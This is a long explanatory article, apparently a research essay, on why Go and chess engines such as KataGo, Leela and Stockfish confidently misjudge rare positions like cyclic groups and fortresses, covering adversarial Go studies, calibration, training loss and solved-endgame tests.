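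Other mistakes could also explain the results on the paired boards. For example, the network might treat any stones inside a closed loop as captured, which would give the ring a large eye and make it look safe. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding liberties to the ring one at a time. If the network is double counting, the error in its count should grow with each added liberty, whereas the imaginary eye would be there however many liberties the ring had. Stronger evidence would come from finding the running totals inside the network, correcting them, and checking whether its reading changed.

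The network can also misjudge a loop that isn't complete. In the game that Kellin Pelrine analysed move by move, the ring still lacked a stone at move 189, when KataGo missed its last chance to save it. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treated it as a loop anyway. A literal walk from stone to stone would stop at the gap, but Go players often regard two stones as connected if the opponent can't separate them, so the network's version of the walk may cross such gaps.

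### Are convolutional networks to blame?

A convolutional network can easily compute running totals that move one step at a time, so this design was an obvious possible cause. All the engines known to be vulnerable to the attack use it, although this is only probable for closed-source programs such as FineArt.

A local decision in Go can depend on a ko in the opposite corner or on who is ahead, so one of Wu's first additions to the AlphaZero design lets KataGo's network gather information from the whole board within a single layer. But a summary of the whole board doesn't identify which stones belong to which group.

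A lack of layers doesn't explain the error either. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, one 6-block network has too few layers to perceive the whole board at once and may be unusually weak in positions with very large groups. But the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, and their adversary also won all 50 games against a 60-block version that had not yet trained on loops and used 200 visits per move. If the running-total account is right, extra layers would only let the total go around the loop more times.

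Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a strong Go engine with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, instead of a convolutional backbone. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets information pass directly between any two patches, even across the whole board.

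The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output heads but trained the transformer only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have copied the error from a convolutional engine. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the final network had 16 layers. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of the strongest professionals with 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after falling behind in a complicated corner opening that has troubled other engines, and its opponent agreed to avoid this opening in the rematch.

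The transformer also misjudged loops. Wang's original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits per move, even though amateurs can beat this adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, and it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the computation used to train the transformer.

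In one of these games, described on the *Vision transformer* page, the adversary built a group in the centre by move 49, and the transformer slowly surrounded it, completing a loop at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the stones inside, which should have ended the danger, but the adversary played back into the empty space and made a new group there. By move 283 the loop could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine, playing by hand, also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits per move.

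The transformer misjudged loops even on boards as small as 11×11. Such a board has only 36 patches, and every layer links all of them, so the errors can't be caused by information having too far to travel.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network with the same settings for comparison. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, even though that adversary had never trained against the convolutional network, so the attack didn't depend on a feature specific to transformers. However, the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which may mean that transformers resist the attack slightly better at equal strength.

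Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they got stronger. A shortcut could explain this, because an opponent can exploit one only after the network has learned it. But weaker networks may also survive by luck. Wang and colleagues saw an early version of KataGo escape some attacks because it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, like a beginner who can't tell which ones are needed.

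The experiment shows that an engine can make this error without a convolutional backbone. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. That is too strong for KataGo itself, since two designs could reach the same mistake in different ways. A transformer also has to determine which stones are connected, and it may learn its own version of the running total. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

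### A mixed design, and KataGo's new networks

A network that combines the two designs has done better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared two 10-block networks, one fully convolutional and one with three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. Both learned from a million games between strong human players on the online platform Tygem, without self-play.

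The researchers tested both networks on 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo, each containing a loop. They first measured how well each network predicted who would own the stones in the end, and then had it play on against the adversary 30 times from each game's loop position:

| Network | Squared error on ownership | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.58 | 70.4% |
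| Mixed | 1.07 | 23.9% |

The improvement is large, but the mixed network's error is still high. Its ownership predictions run from −1 for White to +1 for Black, so a fully confident prediction has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 4 if it is wrong. A prediction of 0, which favours neither player, always has an error of 1. The mixed network would therefore have scored slightly better by giving 0 every time. An average of 1.07 is what a network would get if it were always fully confident and were wrong 27% of the time, which is close to the share of games it lost. (This assumes that the average covers the stones in the loops. An average error of 2.58 over the whole board would be implausibly large.)

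The adversary had also never trained against either network. Further training raised its win rate against the pure transformer from 2.5% to 78%, so the mixed network's 24% loss rate against the unadapted adversary may greatly understate that network's weakness.

The mixed network was also better at ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it flees in a zigzag across the board. Ju and colleagues trained a small add-on to each network to predict whether the group would escape, which was 80% accurate with the mixed network and 59% with the convolutional one. A ladder isn't a loop, so the transformer blocks probably help with long patterns in general and may not correct any particular fault in counting.

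KataGo has since changed design, and in September 2026 its training site announced that training was going well with new transformer networks. The announcement concerns their speed and strength, so how they judge groups that form loops is still unknown. Even if they do better, the improvement could come from the positions with loops that KataGo's training has included since December 2022 rather than from the new design.

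### Rare loops, or a weakness of deep learning?

Tseng and colleagues rule out convolution and suggest that the likely cause is self-play, or possibly deep learning more generally. Playing only against copies of itself may not push an engine to explore unusual positions, so it could learn a way of judging groups that its games never test.

The results of Ju and colleagues make it less likely that self-play is the cause. Their convolutional network learned entirely from human games and still misjudged most of the loops. It was much smaller than KataGo's main networks and started from positions that were already dangerous, so weak play may explain some of its losses, but it doesn't explain the ownership errors as easily. Large loops are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu says that even professional games contain too few to train on.

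Rarity explains why a network has little reason to learn the correct count, but not why it still makes mistakes after seeing many examples. In the podcast interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because people added such positions to its training by hand. It still fails on some combinations of loop size, liberties, eyes and kos. People usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of most of the combinations. The best current explanation is that loops are too rare for the network to learn about them from ordinary games, and that what it learns from added examples doesn't carry over well to new positions.

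A suggestion from the forum thread could help separate the two explanations. Another member, luigi, passed on a remark that these shapes are more common in toroidal Go, which is played on a board whose opposite edges join, and asked whether KataGo should train on that too. A network trained on this game would have many loops in its training data. If it judged them correctly there, rarity would be the main reason ordinary networks fail. If it still misjudged them, rarity could not be the explanation, and the fault would more likely lie in how these networks learn.

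## Why do neural chess engines misjudge fortresses?

Chess engines also give highly confident but wrong evaluations of fortresses, unbreakable defences that people knew about long before there were engines. *Constructing the Fortress*, an article by redandblack for amateur players, recommends fortresses as a way to rescue lost games. An engine may score the resulting draw as a certain win for the side with more pieces.

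### What makes a fortress hold

In *Formal definition of fortresses*, Hedinn Steingrimsson asked a computer-chess forum whether a formal definition exists and quoted an informal one from Wikipedia. In a typical fortress, the stronger side can't open a path with a pawn move or capture, its pawns are firmly blocked, and its king can't get in. The defender also needs a supply of harmless moves, because players can't pass and being forced to make a different move can ruin a solid defence.

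*The Wrong-Coloured Bishop*, by bigbrainchess_08, describes a standard example of a fortress. White has a king, a bishop that moves on the light squares, and a pawn on the h-file, the rightmost column from White's side. Black has only a king, but it is close enough to reach h8, the corner square where the pawn would become a queen. White is four points ahead on material, but tablebases give the result as a draw.

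Black keeps the king on the four corner squares g7, g8, h7 and h8. Each of these touches the other three, and kings may not stand next to each other, so White's king can't enter the corner. White's other pieces can't attack h8 either, because the bishop can't reach dark squares and a pawn on the h-file attacks only squares on the g-file.

Black's king can therefore always step back to h8, where nothing can give check. If White covers the three squares next to the king there, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. If the pawn reaches h8 and becomes a queen, the king captures it.

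This argument holds however many light-squared bishops White has. Two more would raise White's material lead from four points to ten, and the game would still be a draw.

The proof describes a family of positions and shows that, whatever White plays, Black can stay inside the family and never be checkmated. Defining a fortress as any position in such a family comes close to the formal definition Steingrimsson asked for, but it is too broad, because every position that Black can hold belongs to one. In a fortress, the family has a short description, such as "Black's king is on one of these four squares", so a person can understand the whole defence at once.

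### A queen for a knight

A larger fortress saved Leela Chess Zero in a game against Stockfish in April 2025. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) explains that Stockfish, playing White, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win another pawn. Stockfish scored the position as essentially a certain win.

Stockfish moved a knight to f5, where a pawn on e4 protected it. Leela captured the knight with its queen (47...Qxf5), and the pawn recaptured. Leela gave up nine points of material for three, which increased Stockfish's lead from one point to seven.

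White now had a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight, but could not break through. On each of the four files on the left, a white pawn and a black pawn blocked each other. On the right, a black bishop soon blocked White's pawn on f5, and a black pawn blocked the one on h5. Black's pawns on e5 and g5 were well protected. White's king could advance only as far as e4 or g4.

White's recapture helped complete the wall, because the pawn on f5 blocked the diagonals the queen needed. Uski posted the full game in *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, on a computer-chess forum where other members analysed it with several engines. One member, Eelco de Groot, tried a version with White's king on g4, where it could recapture on f5. The sacrifice then failed, because White's king was already inside the wall.

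In the real game, neither side captured anything or moved a pawn for the next 34 moves. Leela moved its king, rook and knight back and forth. From move 83, Stockfish gave up both rooks for Black's rook and a pawn, then pushed its f-pawn to open a path for the queen. The pawn reached f7, where Black's knight blocked it. The queen went to e4 nine times, aiming up the e-file, and each time Leela blocked the file by moving its bishop to e5. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

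The forum members also tested engines on the position just before the queen sacrifice. These are the scores after 47...Qxf5, in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White:

| Engine | Amount of search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | About 5 minutes | +3.12 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 6.2 billion positions | +2.14 |
| Stockfish 17.1, after analysing later positions from the game | 8.9 billion positions | +1.99 |
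| Leela 0.31.2 | 12 million positions | +1.02 |
| Crystal, a modified Stockfish | 113 billion positions | +0.11 |

The position is almost certainly a draw, although it has too many pieces for a tablebase to confirm this. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) equates a Stockfish score of +3 with a chance of winning above 99%. A forum member ran Stockfish 17.1 on the position at move 81, after the fortress had held for more than 30 moves, and the score was still +1.03, or about a 50% chance that White would win.

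Leela picked the right move, the queen sacrifice, almost immediately, but still gave White a substantial chance of winning. One version scored the sacrifice at +0.85 for White and the next-best move at +8.27. More search didn't bring the score closer to zero. In a ten-minute run, it rose from +0.88 after the first few seconds to +1.02 at the end. Leela calculates its pawn scores from its win, draw and loss probabilities, so they aren't exactly comparable with Stockfish's.

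Crystal came closest to the true result, but it took 27 minutes. An earlier run had reached 0.00 in under four minutes, but the member who ran it suspected that the program still had results from previous analysis in memory, so they repeated the test.

### Is Leela better at fortresses than Stockfish?

Monroe and Chalmers, who trained several of Leela's networks, describe another game in which Leela drew a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress. They gave a position from this game to their largest network, without search. Its policy head gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. Its value head gave Leela a 2.2% chance of winning, a 76.3% chance of drawing and a 21.5% chance of losing. Stockfish scored the same position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. The position is a draw, so the network overestimated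 the risk of losing, but its estimate was far closer to the truth than Stockfish's score.

The network's evaluations also depend on whether pieces can move. In a third game, Leela, playing Black, trapped a white rook with the help of White's own pawn on b2. The network gave Leela a 40.3% chance of winning. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the pawn, so that the rook could no longer be trapped, its estimate fell to 17.1%, even though White now had less material.

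Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their networks' strengths, so the positions don't show how often Leela gets fortresses right. Some commentators claim that Leela does no better than Stockfish, particularly on artificial positions. Steingrimsson published a fairer test in 2021, a set of positions chosen in advance. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that Leela generalised poorly to that set.

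Czech, Blüml and colleagues, including Steingrimsson, report in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2024) that results on the set improved when a network predicted wins, draws and losses separately. A separate output for draws should help, because the network can then learn that a blocked position is drawn whichever side has more pieces. Czech and colleagues also suggest predicting how many moves the game has left. This could help with fortresses, since a game can last another fifty moves or more after the defence is complete.

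Leela's networks have changed a great deal since 2021. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer design makes Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than an earlier convolutional network did. Versions of Leela with this design have won several tournaments that included Stockfish. But these wins don't show how much better the new networks are at judging fortresses.

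Stockfish can misjudge fortresses in ordinary engine matches too. It won a 100-game match against Leela that ended in January 2025, but two of the games ended in fortresses with a queen against a rook, and for a while Stockfish evaluated one of them as a win, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), a blog report on the match. The report also describes very large differences between the two engines' evaluations as rare in recent matches of this kind.

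Stockfish's developers have had little reason to fix the problem. They test proposed changes by having versions of the engine play each other, and recognising fortresses earns few extra points in those games. A stronger version can also be worse at a specialised task. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, Uski gave three versions ten seconds for each of 600 problems with long forced checkmates. Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, solved 288, Stockfish 18 solved 268, and Stockfish 19 solved 243.

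Leela's newer networks probably handle fortresses that arise in normal games better than Stockfish does, but the evidence is a handful of games, and Leela's score in the April game was still far from a drawn evaluation. There is much less reason to trust either engine on an artificial fortress.

### Why extra material misleads the network

Extra material nearly always wins in the training games. Suppose one side has a queen for a knight in a thousand training positions, of which 990 are wins and ten are fortresses. If the network can't tell the fortresses from the others, it will learn to give them all a 99% chance of a win.

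Fortresses are hard to tell apart from winnable positions because a tiny change can open a fortress. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai, Hazai gave up his queen for a knight to close the position. According to The Spectator, White would have won easily if the white queen could have come out through h3. Hazai gave up a pawn to close that route too, and the game was drawn. A network has to evaluate two positions very differently when they differ by only one such gap, although in most of its training data a small change to a pawn barely affects the result.

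The size of the material lead may also matter. *Diversifying AI* includes a series of related drawn positions, based on a puzzle by Roger Penrose, and notes that Stockfish fails on one of them. The paper suggests that engines may go wrong once the lead passes some threshold.

Stockfish's network learned partly from Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions, according to the announcement of Stockfish 18. If Leela's networks evaluate some fortresses correctly, the training data may have included those evaluations. But Stockfish's network is far smaller than Leela's, so it probably can't reproduce such fine distinctions.

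### Why the search doesn't find the draw

A search can detect a draw in a fortress in two ways, by reaching a repeated position or the fifty-move limit. White can easily avoid repetition, because a queen, two rooks and a king have enough different arrangements to last for fifty moves. At each turn, the search compares a repetition, worth zero, with a new arrangement that the network scores at +3, so it chooses the new arrangement.

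The search then stops, perhaps 20 or 30 moves ahead, and evaluates the final position. Nothing important has changed by then, so the network gives much the same score as at the start. Billions of lines can end this way without revealing the draw, because each one shows only that White hasn't made progress yet. A proof that White can never make progress must cover the whole family of positions, not just those in a single line.

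The fifty-move limit is 100 half-moves away, counting each player's move separately. If both sides had only two sensible moves at every turn, an alpha-beta search to that depth would have to evaluate about 2 × 2⁵⁰ final positions, or 2.3 quadrillion, even under ideal conditions. In one of the forum tests, Stockfish examined about 34 million positions per second, and at that speed the search would take about two years. Engines avoid much of this work by storing results for positions they have already searched, but real positions offer far more than two moves.

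White can also restart the fifty-move count with a capture or a pawn move, even a bad one. In the forum's analysis from move 81, Stockfish's predicted line moved pieces around until move 97 and then gave up a rook for the pawn on g5. The last capture in the game had been on move 48, so Black could have claimed a draw one move later. The fifty-move limit probably explains the timing, since White loses nothing by waiting until then, and the capture gives the search another fifty moves.

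Leela's network receives the current fifty-move count and a record of repeated positions as inputs, so it could learn to lower its estimated chance of winning as the limit approaches. However, the count is close to zero when a fortress has just formed, which is when recognising it would be most useful. In early experiments by Monroe and colleagues, these and the network's other extra inputs made no noticeable difference to performance.

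Looking further ahead can even make the error worse. De Groot ran Promenade, another modified version of Stockfish, on the position before White's knight moved to f5. It recommended the knight move from the start, and over six minutes its score for White rose from +2.60 to +4.24. None of the lines it displayed included the queen sacrifice.

### When is a positive score a mistake?

Network errors and search errors can occur separately. In the fortress that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela's network evaluated the position as a probable draw without looking ahead, while Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and did not find the draw. Both kinds of error contributed to Stockfish's +7 evaluation, because its network misjudged the blocked positions and its search couldn't reach far enough to correct them.

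A positive score in a fortress can be justified even though the correct result is a draw. White often has the only winning chances, since Black could still blunder while White is in no danger. Leela's +1.02 in the April game may partly reflect this, but it seems too high for a defence that needs so little calculation.

Stockfish's +3.12 can't be explained in this way, because it is wrong even as a forecast of self-play. The score means that White is expected to win almost every game against an equally strong engine. But two copies of Stockfish continuing from the position after White's recapture would very probably draw, because Black mainly has to move pieces back and forth.

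### How fortresses differ from loops in Go

In self-play, a vulnerable loop of Go stones may survive because neither copy of KataGo detects the weakness. But a fortress in chess ends in a draw even if neither engine identifies it, because the stronger side fails to win.

This difference affects training. If the defender holds a fortress in self-play, the game is recorded as a draw, which corrects the network's evaluation. In Go, if neither copy of the network attacks a vulnerable loop, the result appears to confirm that the loop is safe. More self-play should therefore help more with fortresses than with loops, provided that enough fortresses occur. The correction is incomplete because Monroe and Chalmers also train their networks to predict the search's own evaluations from self-play, which can repeat the original mistake in a fortress.

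KataGo usually loses the game when it misjudges a loop, while a chess engine that overestimates its chances against a fortress usually draws instead of winning, a loss of half a point. Stockfish still won the match that included the April 2025 game.

The defender can also lose half a point by failing to enter a fortress that would have drawn the game. In the forum tests, Stockfish 16.1 needed more than four minutes to find Black's queen sacrifice. Until then it ranked other moves higher, scoring them at around +4 for White. In a faster game, it might have played one of those moves and lost.

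People found fortresses without training an adversary, which is how Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack. Hazai built a fortress at a junior tournament in 1970, and composers have made artificial ones. People find these positions because they can follow the idea behind them. The known fortresses may therefore reveal only the errors that people easily spot, and engines may misjudge other positions for reasons nobody has noticed.

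## How can an engine be accurate on average and certain of something false?

Stockfish loses very few points by misjudging fortresses, and KataGo loses to hardly anyone except opponents who build loops. A badly wrong evaluation in a rare kind of position barely changes an engine's results, or its calibration and training loss, the two averages that measure how good its evaluations are.

### What calibration leaves open

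An evaluator is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write the condition as

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*

Here *x* is a position, *p*(*x*) is its reading, and *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The left side is the average result over all positions with reading *v*. A network that ignored the board and gave White a 50% chance of winning in every position would meet this condition if White won half of the games.

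The average can also hide large differences between groups. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated program that tells some patients they have a 60% risk of cancer. Sixty per cent of them do have it, but they could be made up of two equal groups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The 60% would then be wrong for every patient.

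Suppose an engine gives one side a 99% chance of winning in each of a million positions. If the engine is calibrated, that side loses about 10,000 of them. If 500 of those losses come from one rare kind of position that the favoured side always loses, the other 999,500 positions contain 9,500 losses, and the favoured side wins 99.05% of them. The engine's estimate is almost exactly right for these positions and wrong every time for the rare kind, but it still matches the 99% win rate across all the positions.

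If the 500 losses came on top of the expected 10,000, the win rate would fall to 98.95%. If the positions came from separate games, chance alone would move the number of losses by about 100 either way, so a statistician would notice the extra 500. But the total wouldn't show which positions caused them, and the engine would seem only slightly overconfident.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the average penalty for a forecast into three parts: poor calibration, lumping unlike cases together (the "grouping loss"), and randomness that no forecaster could remove. In the first version of the example, the average penalty, measured as the squared gap between reading and result, is 0.0099. Poor calibration contributes nothing and the grouping loss contributes about 0.0005, so being wrong about all 500 positions accounts for only 5% of the penalty.

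A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the percentages to be right within each of many chosen groups as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu recommend it for cases like a medical program that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with an unusual history. Testing for multicalibration would reveal the error in the example if one of the groups were the rare kind of position, so someone first has to suspect that kind of position or find a way to search for it.

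### Stockfish's percentages

Stockfish's developers convert its scores into probabilities with a formula fitted to games between nearly equal versions of the engine. In September 2026 Robert Nurnberg refitted the formula to 109 million positions from about 2 million games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). A position that Stockfish used to score at +0.78 now gets about +1.00, although the engine plays exactly as before.

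The formula uses only the engine's score and the amount of material on the board. It therefore gives the same probability to a fortress and a winning attack that both score +3 with the same material. Refitting the formula can change that probability, but it will still be the same for both positions.

An early version of the formula made an obvious error of this kind. Joost VandeVondele's original version of July 2020 used the score and the number of moves played, and it matched the game data best for probabilities between 5% and 95%, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020). A forum member soon noticed that it gave White some chance of winning with only the two kings left, when neither side can win. In *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, syzygy (2020) explained that Stockfish had won and lost many test games after scoring a late position at 0.00.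 The percentage was reasonable for late positions with that score overall, but wrong for bare kings.

The current fit excludes positions with less than 17 points of material. Including them made the formula less accurate for positions with more pieces, according to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*. An ending with only a queen against a rook has 14 points of material, so the data used to fit Stockfish's percentages include no examples of it.

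### How hard training pushes against a rare error

KataGo's value head is trained with cross-entropy loss, which Wang and colleagues also used to track its errors during games. If the value head gives a 99% chance of winning in a lost position, the loss for that position is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If this happens in one of every 100,000 training positions, it adds about 0.000046 to the average loss.

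That is tiny compared with the average loss of even perfectly calibrated 99% readings, which is 0.056, about 1,200 times as much, because one in a hundred of those positions is lost. The network could also reduce its average loss by 0.000046 by correcting 2% of its readings from 73% to 70%. Slightly better readings of common positions can therefore reduce the average loss as much as correcting a complete misjudgement of a rare one.

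David Wu's paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), describes a training loss that adds the value loss, multiplied by 1.5, to several other terms, including one for predicting who will own each point. When a large group unexpectedly dies, the ownership loss rises too, so training corrects the error somewhat more strongly than the value loss alone would.

Each mistake can have a large effect on training even when the average error is small. A network typically computes an internal score *s* and converts it to a probability *v* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *s* is *v* − *z*, where *z* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When *v* is 99%, a loss pushes the score down with a strength of 0.99 and a win pushes it up with a strength of 0.01, so one loss balances 99 wins. If one in 100 similar positions is lost and the network can't tell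 it from the won ones, the pushes cancel out and *v* stays at 99% for all of them.

To correct the error, the network has to learn, from few examples, a feature that separates the rare kind of position from the rest. If each training step used 256 positions, one of the rare kind would appear about once in 390 steps. The choice of penalty also matters. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) gives AlphaZero's loss, which penalises the squared gap between the reading and the result. With the same formula for *v*, the slope of the squared gap is 2(*v* − *z*)*v*(1 − *v*). For a lost position read at 99%, that is about 0.02, or one fiftieth of the slope with cross-entropy.

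All this assumes that the training games record the position as lost. When self-play games record a vulnerable loop as a win for its owner, training pushes the engine's 99% estimate of winning even higher.

### Common positions come first

An experiment with simpler games shows the effect of frequency directly. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained small AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In the agents' games, the frequency of the *n*th most common position was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so a few positions occurred very often and an enormous number hardly ever did.

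Connect Four is small enough for a program to compute the exact result of every position. The value head's errors, measured against these results, tended to grow as positions became rarer. Difficulty can't explain this, because the program solved the rarer positions much faster. Those positions usually come later in the game, when fewer continuations remain. The agents had learned the harder positions better because they encountered them more often.

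In checkers and Oware, an African board game, some late positions are among the most common because many games end in similar ways. The largest agents became more accurate on these late positions but less accurate on early ones, which matter more for winning, and they played worse than medium-sized agents. The results support the idea that training favours common positions, but they are averages over many positions, from networks far simpler than KataGo's, and they don't show that networks give rare positions extreme evaluations.

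### A wrong reading that training has no reason to correct

Some evaluations are wrong about perfect play but right about self-play, so training on self-play results won't correct them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network on puzzles that have a winning move. In a group of puzzles where the policy head missed that move, the value head gave the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in puzzles the network solved. Yet in 97% of the missed puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move more highly.

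The low readings make sense for a player who is about to miss the win. A reading of 22% could be a fair forecast of self-play even though the position is won. Researchers can't find this kind of error by comparing readings with self-play results, so they need positions whose exact results they know.

### Leela in solved endings

The most complete tests come from Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every distinct position in three three-piece and six four-piece chess endings where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counted as correct. Haque added a 1% random sample of a harder ending, queen and rook against queen. Error rates fell steeply with search:

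| Endings | Positions tested | No search | 400 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20.6 million | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces | 830,716 | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.028% |

An early, somewhat smaller version of the network, trained for only 60 updates from random play, made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions without search. The strong version made mistakes in 0.23%, so training had removed almost all of the errors.

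The remaining mistakes were unevenly spread. In queen against rook, draws make up only about 3.5% of the positions. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 2% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. In the five-piece ending, it also made mistakes more often in draws (5.2%) than in wins (1.1%). This fits the pattern of rare exceptions inside a class that is usually won, but in several of the four-piece endings, Leela did better in draws.

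Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by how many moves away checkmate was. Without search, Leela made more mistakes at distances that had few positions, even when the win was short and easy. The researchers counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in Leela's self-play games for future work. A type of position can be rare in the tablebase but common in those games, or the reverse, so the result doesn't show that the network made these mistakes because it had seen too few such positions in training.

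These figures count wrong moves, but one of the examples also includes a confidently wrong evaluation. White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, against a king and a rook, and must answer a check. Two king moves win and a third only draws. The value head outputs the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. It gave 0.914 for the position after the drawing move, which means it put White's winning chance at 91% or more in a drawn position. It gave only 0.850 for the position after one of the winning moves.

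### Stockfish in the same kind of test

In 2023, Sadmine and colleagues compared Leela's choices with those of Stockfish 15.1. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, both somewhat higher than Leela's rates. Stockfish's worst result was in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where it chose a losing move 9.6% of the time. It also made mistakes in 4.3% of the won positions and 7.5% of the drawn ones with a bishop and knight against a pawn.

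The strangest mistakes came with a queen and rook against a single pawn. Stockfish went wrong in only 0.26% of the won positions, but in 87% of those cases one of its pieces was already attacking the pawn. Human players would rarely miss the chance to take it. Calculated from the study's totals, Stockfish's error rate was about five times as high when the pawn was under attack as when it was safe. In most of the other endings, mistakes were less common when the pawn was under attack, so Stockfish has no general tendency to miss pawn captures.

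The study set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered. At full strength, the same version had a rating above 4000 on some lists, according to Stockfish's FAQ. Some of the mistakes may therefore come from the reduced setting rather than from what the network had learned.

### KataGo in solved Go endgames

Go has no tablebases for full-size boards, but mathematicians can solve some endgames exactly. Near the end of a game, safe stones may divide the board into separate small areas. A program can then work out the value of each area and combine the values to find the best move, without searching every sequence on the whole board.

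Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used 22 such problems from the book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The researchers also used a version of the problems with clearer boundaries between the areas, and two larger sets of positions that they derived from these. They ran each test five times and counted how often a strong KataGo network chose a winning move:

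| Set | Positions | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The first two sets are difficult because most problems have only one or two winning moves. Many positions in the other sets have four to ten winning moves and fewer areas left to play in. Small mistakes still added up over a whole game. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo, with a short search, played White against the exact solver from 120 winning positions in the third set and lost 11 times. The solver won all 120 when it played White.

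KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors, narrow strips of open points along which both players can gain territory. Several corridors may offer moves of almost equal value, and the order in which the players take them decides who gains the half point. KataGo often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. In ordinary games this difference seldom decides who wins, so training gives the value head little signal for learning it.

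A similar gap appeared when KataGo did win. In the simplified problems with a single best type of move, KataGo without search always found a winning move but chose the most valuable one only 73% of the time. Choosing a smaller move doesn't change the result as long as KataGo still wins by half a point.

In one of the original problems, KataGo put White's chance of winning at 30% to 34% even after a long search, although White has a forced win. That estimate is wrong if both sides play perfectly, but it isn't very confident, and it may even be a fair forecast for KataGo, which didn't find the only winning move. In another problem, Husna and Müller found that KataGo gave high winning chances to losing moves as well as winning ones. This second error is closer to the cyclic attack, because a player couldn't tell from KataGo's estimates that the losing moves were bad.

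### Revised verdicts on the 9×9 board

KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board cover positions much closer to normal play. They contain KataGo's estimates for millions of positions, which anyone can browse online. The 2026 edition has about 70% more data than the previous one, from 2024, according to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post by the person who uploaded the new edition.

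Most opening lines that the old books treated as draws stayed draws. (Draws are possible because White's bonus in these books is a whole number.) The estimates for many inferior moves shifted closer to 0% or 100%. Some positions flipped from winning to losing, all of them apparently deep in the books. Other estimates changed by less, often for moves that had looked close to a draw but slightly worse than the best ones. The changes went both ways, and at least one move that had seemed to be losing no longer did in the new analysis.

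The uploader knew of no major opening line that had reversed. That is reassuring about the positions that KataGo had analysed most, but it isn't based on a systematic count, and the post doesn't say how many flips there were. The new estimates aren't exact either, so a flip proves that one of the two editions was wrong, but not which. The uploader suggests investigating such a position by playing on from it, with each edition choosing the moves for the side it favours, until the tactic behind the disagreement appears.

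### Error rates depend on the choice of positions

None of these tests gives an error rate for chess or Go as a whole. The Alberta chess studies gave every position in an ending equal weight, including many that rarely occur in a game. Mathematicians designed the Go problems to be difficult. An engine's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on all kinds of positions, weighted by how often each kind comes up, which depends on the opponent.

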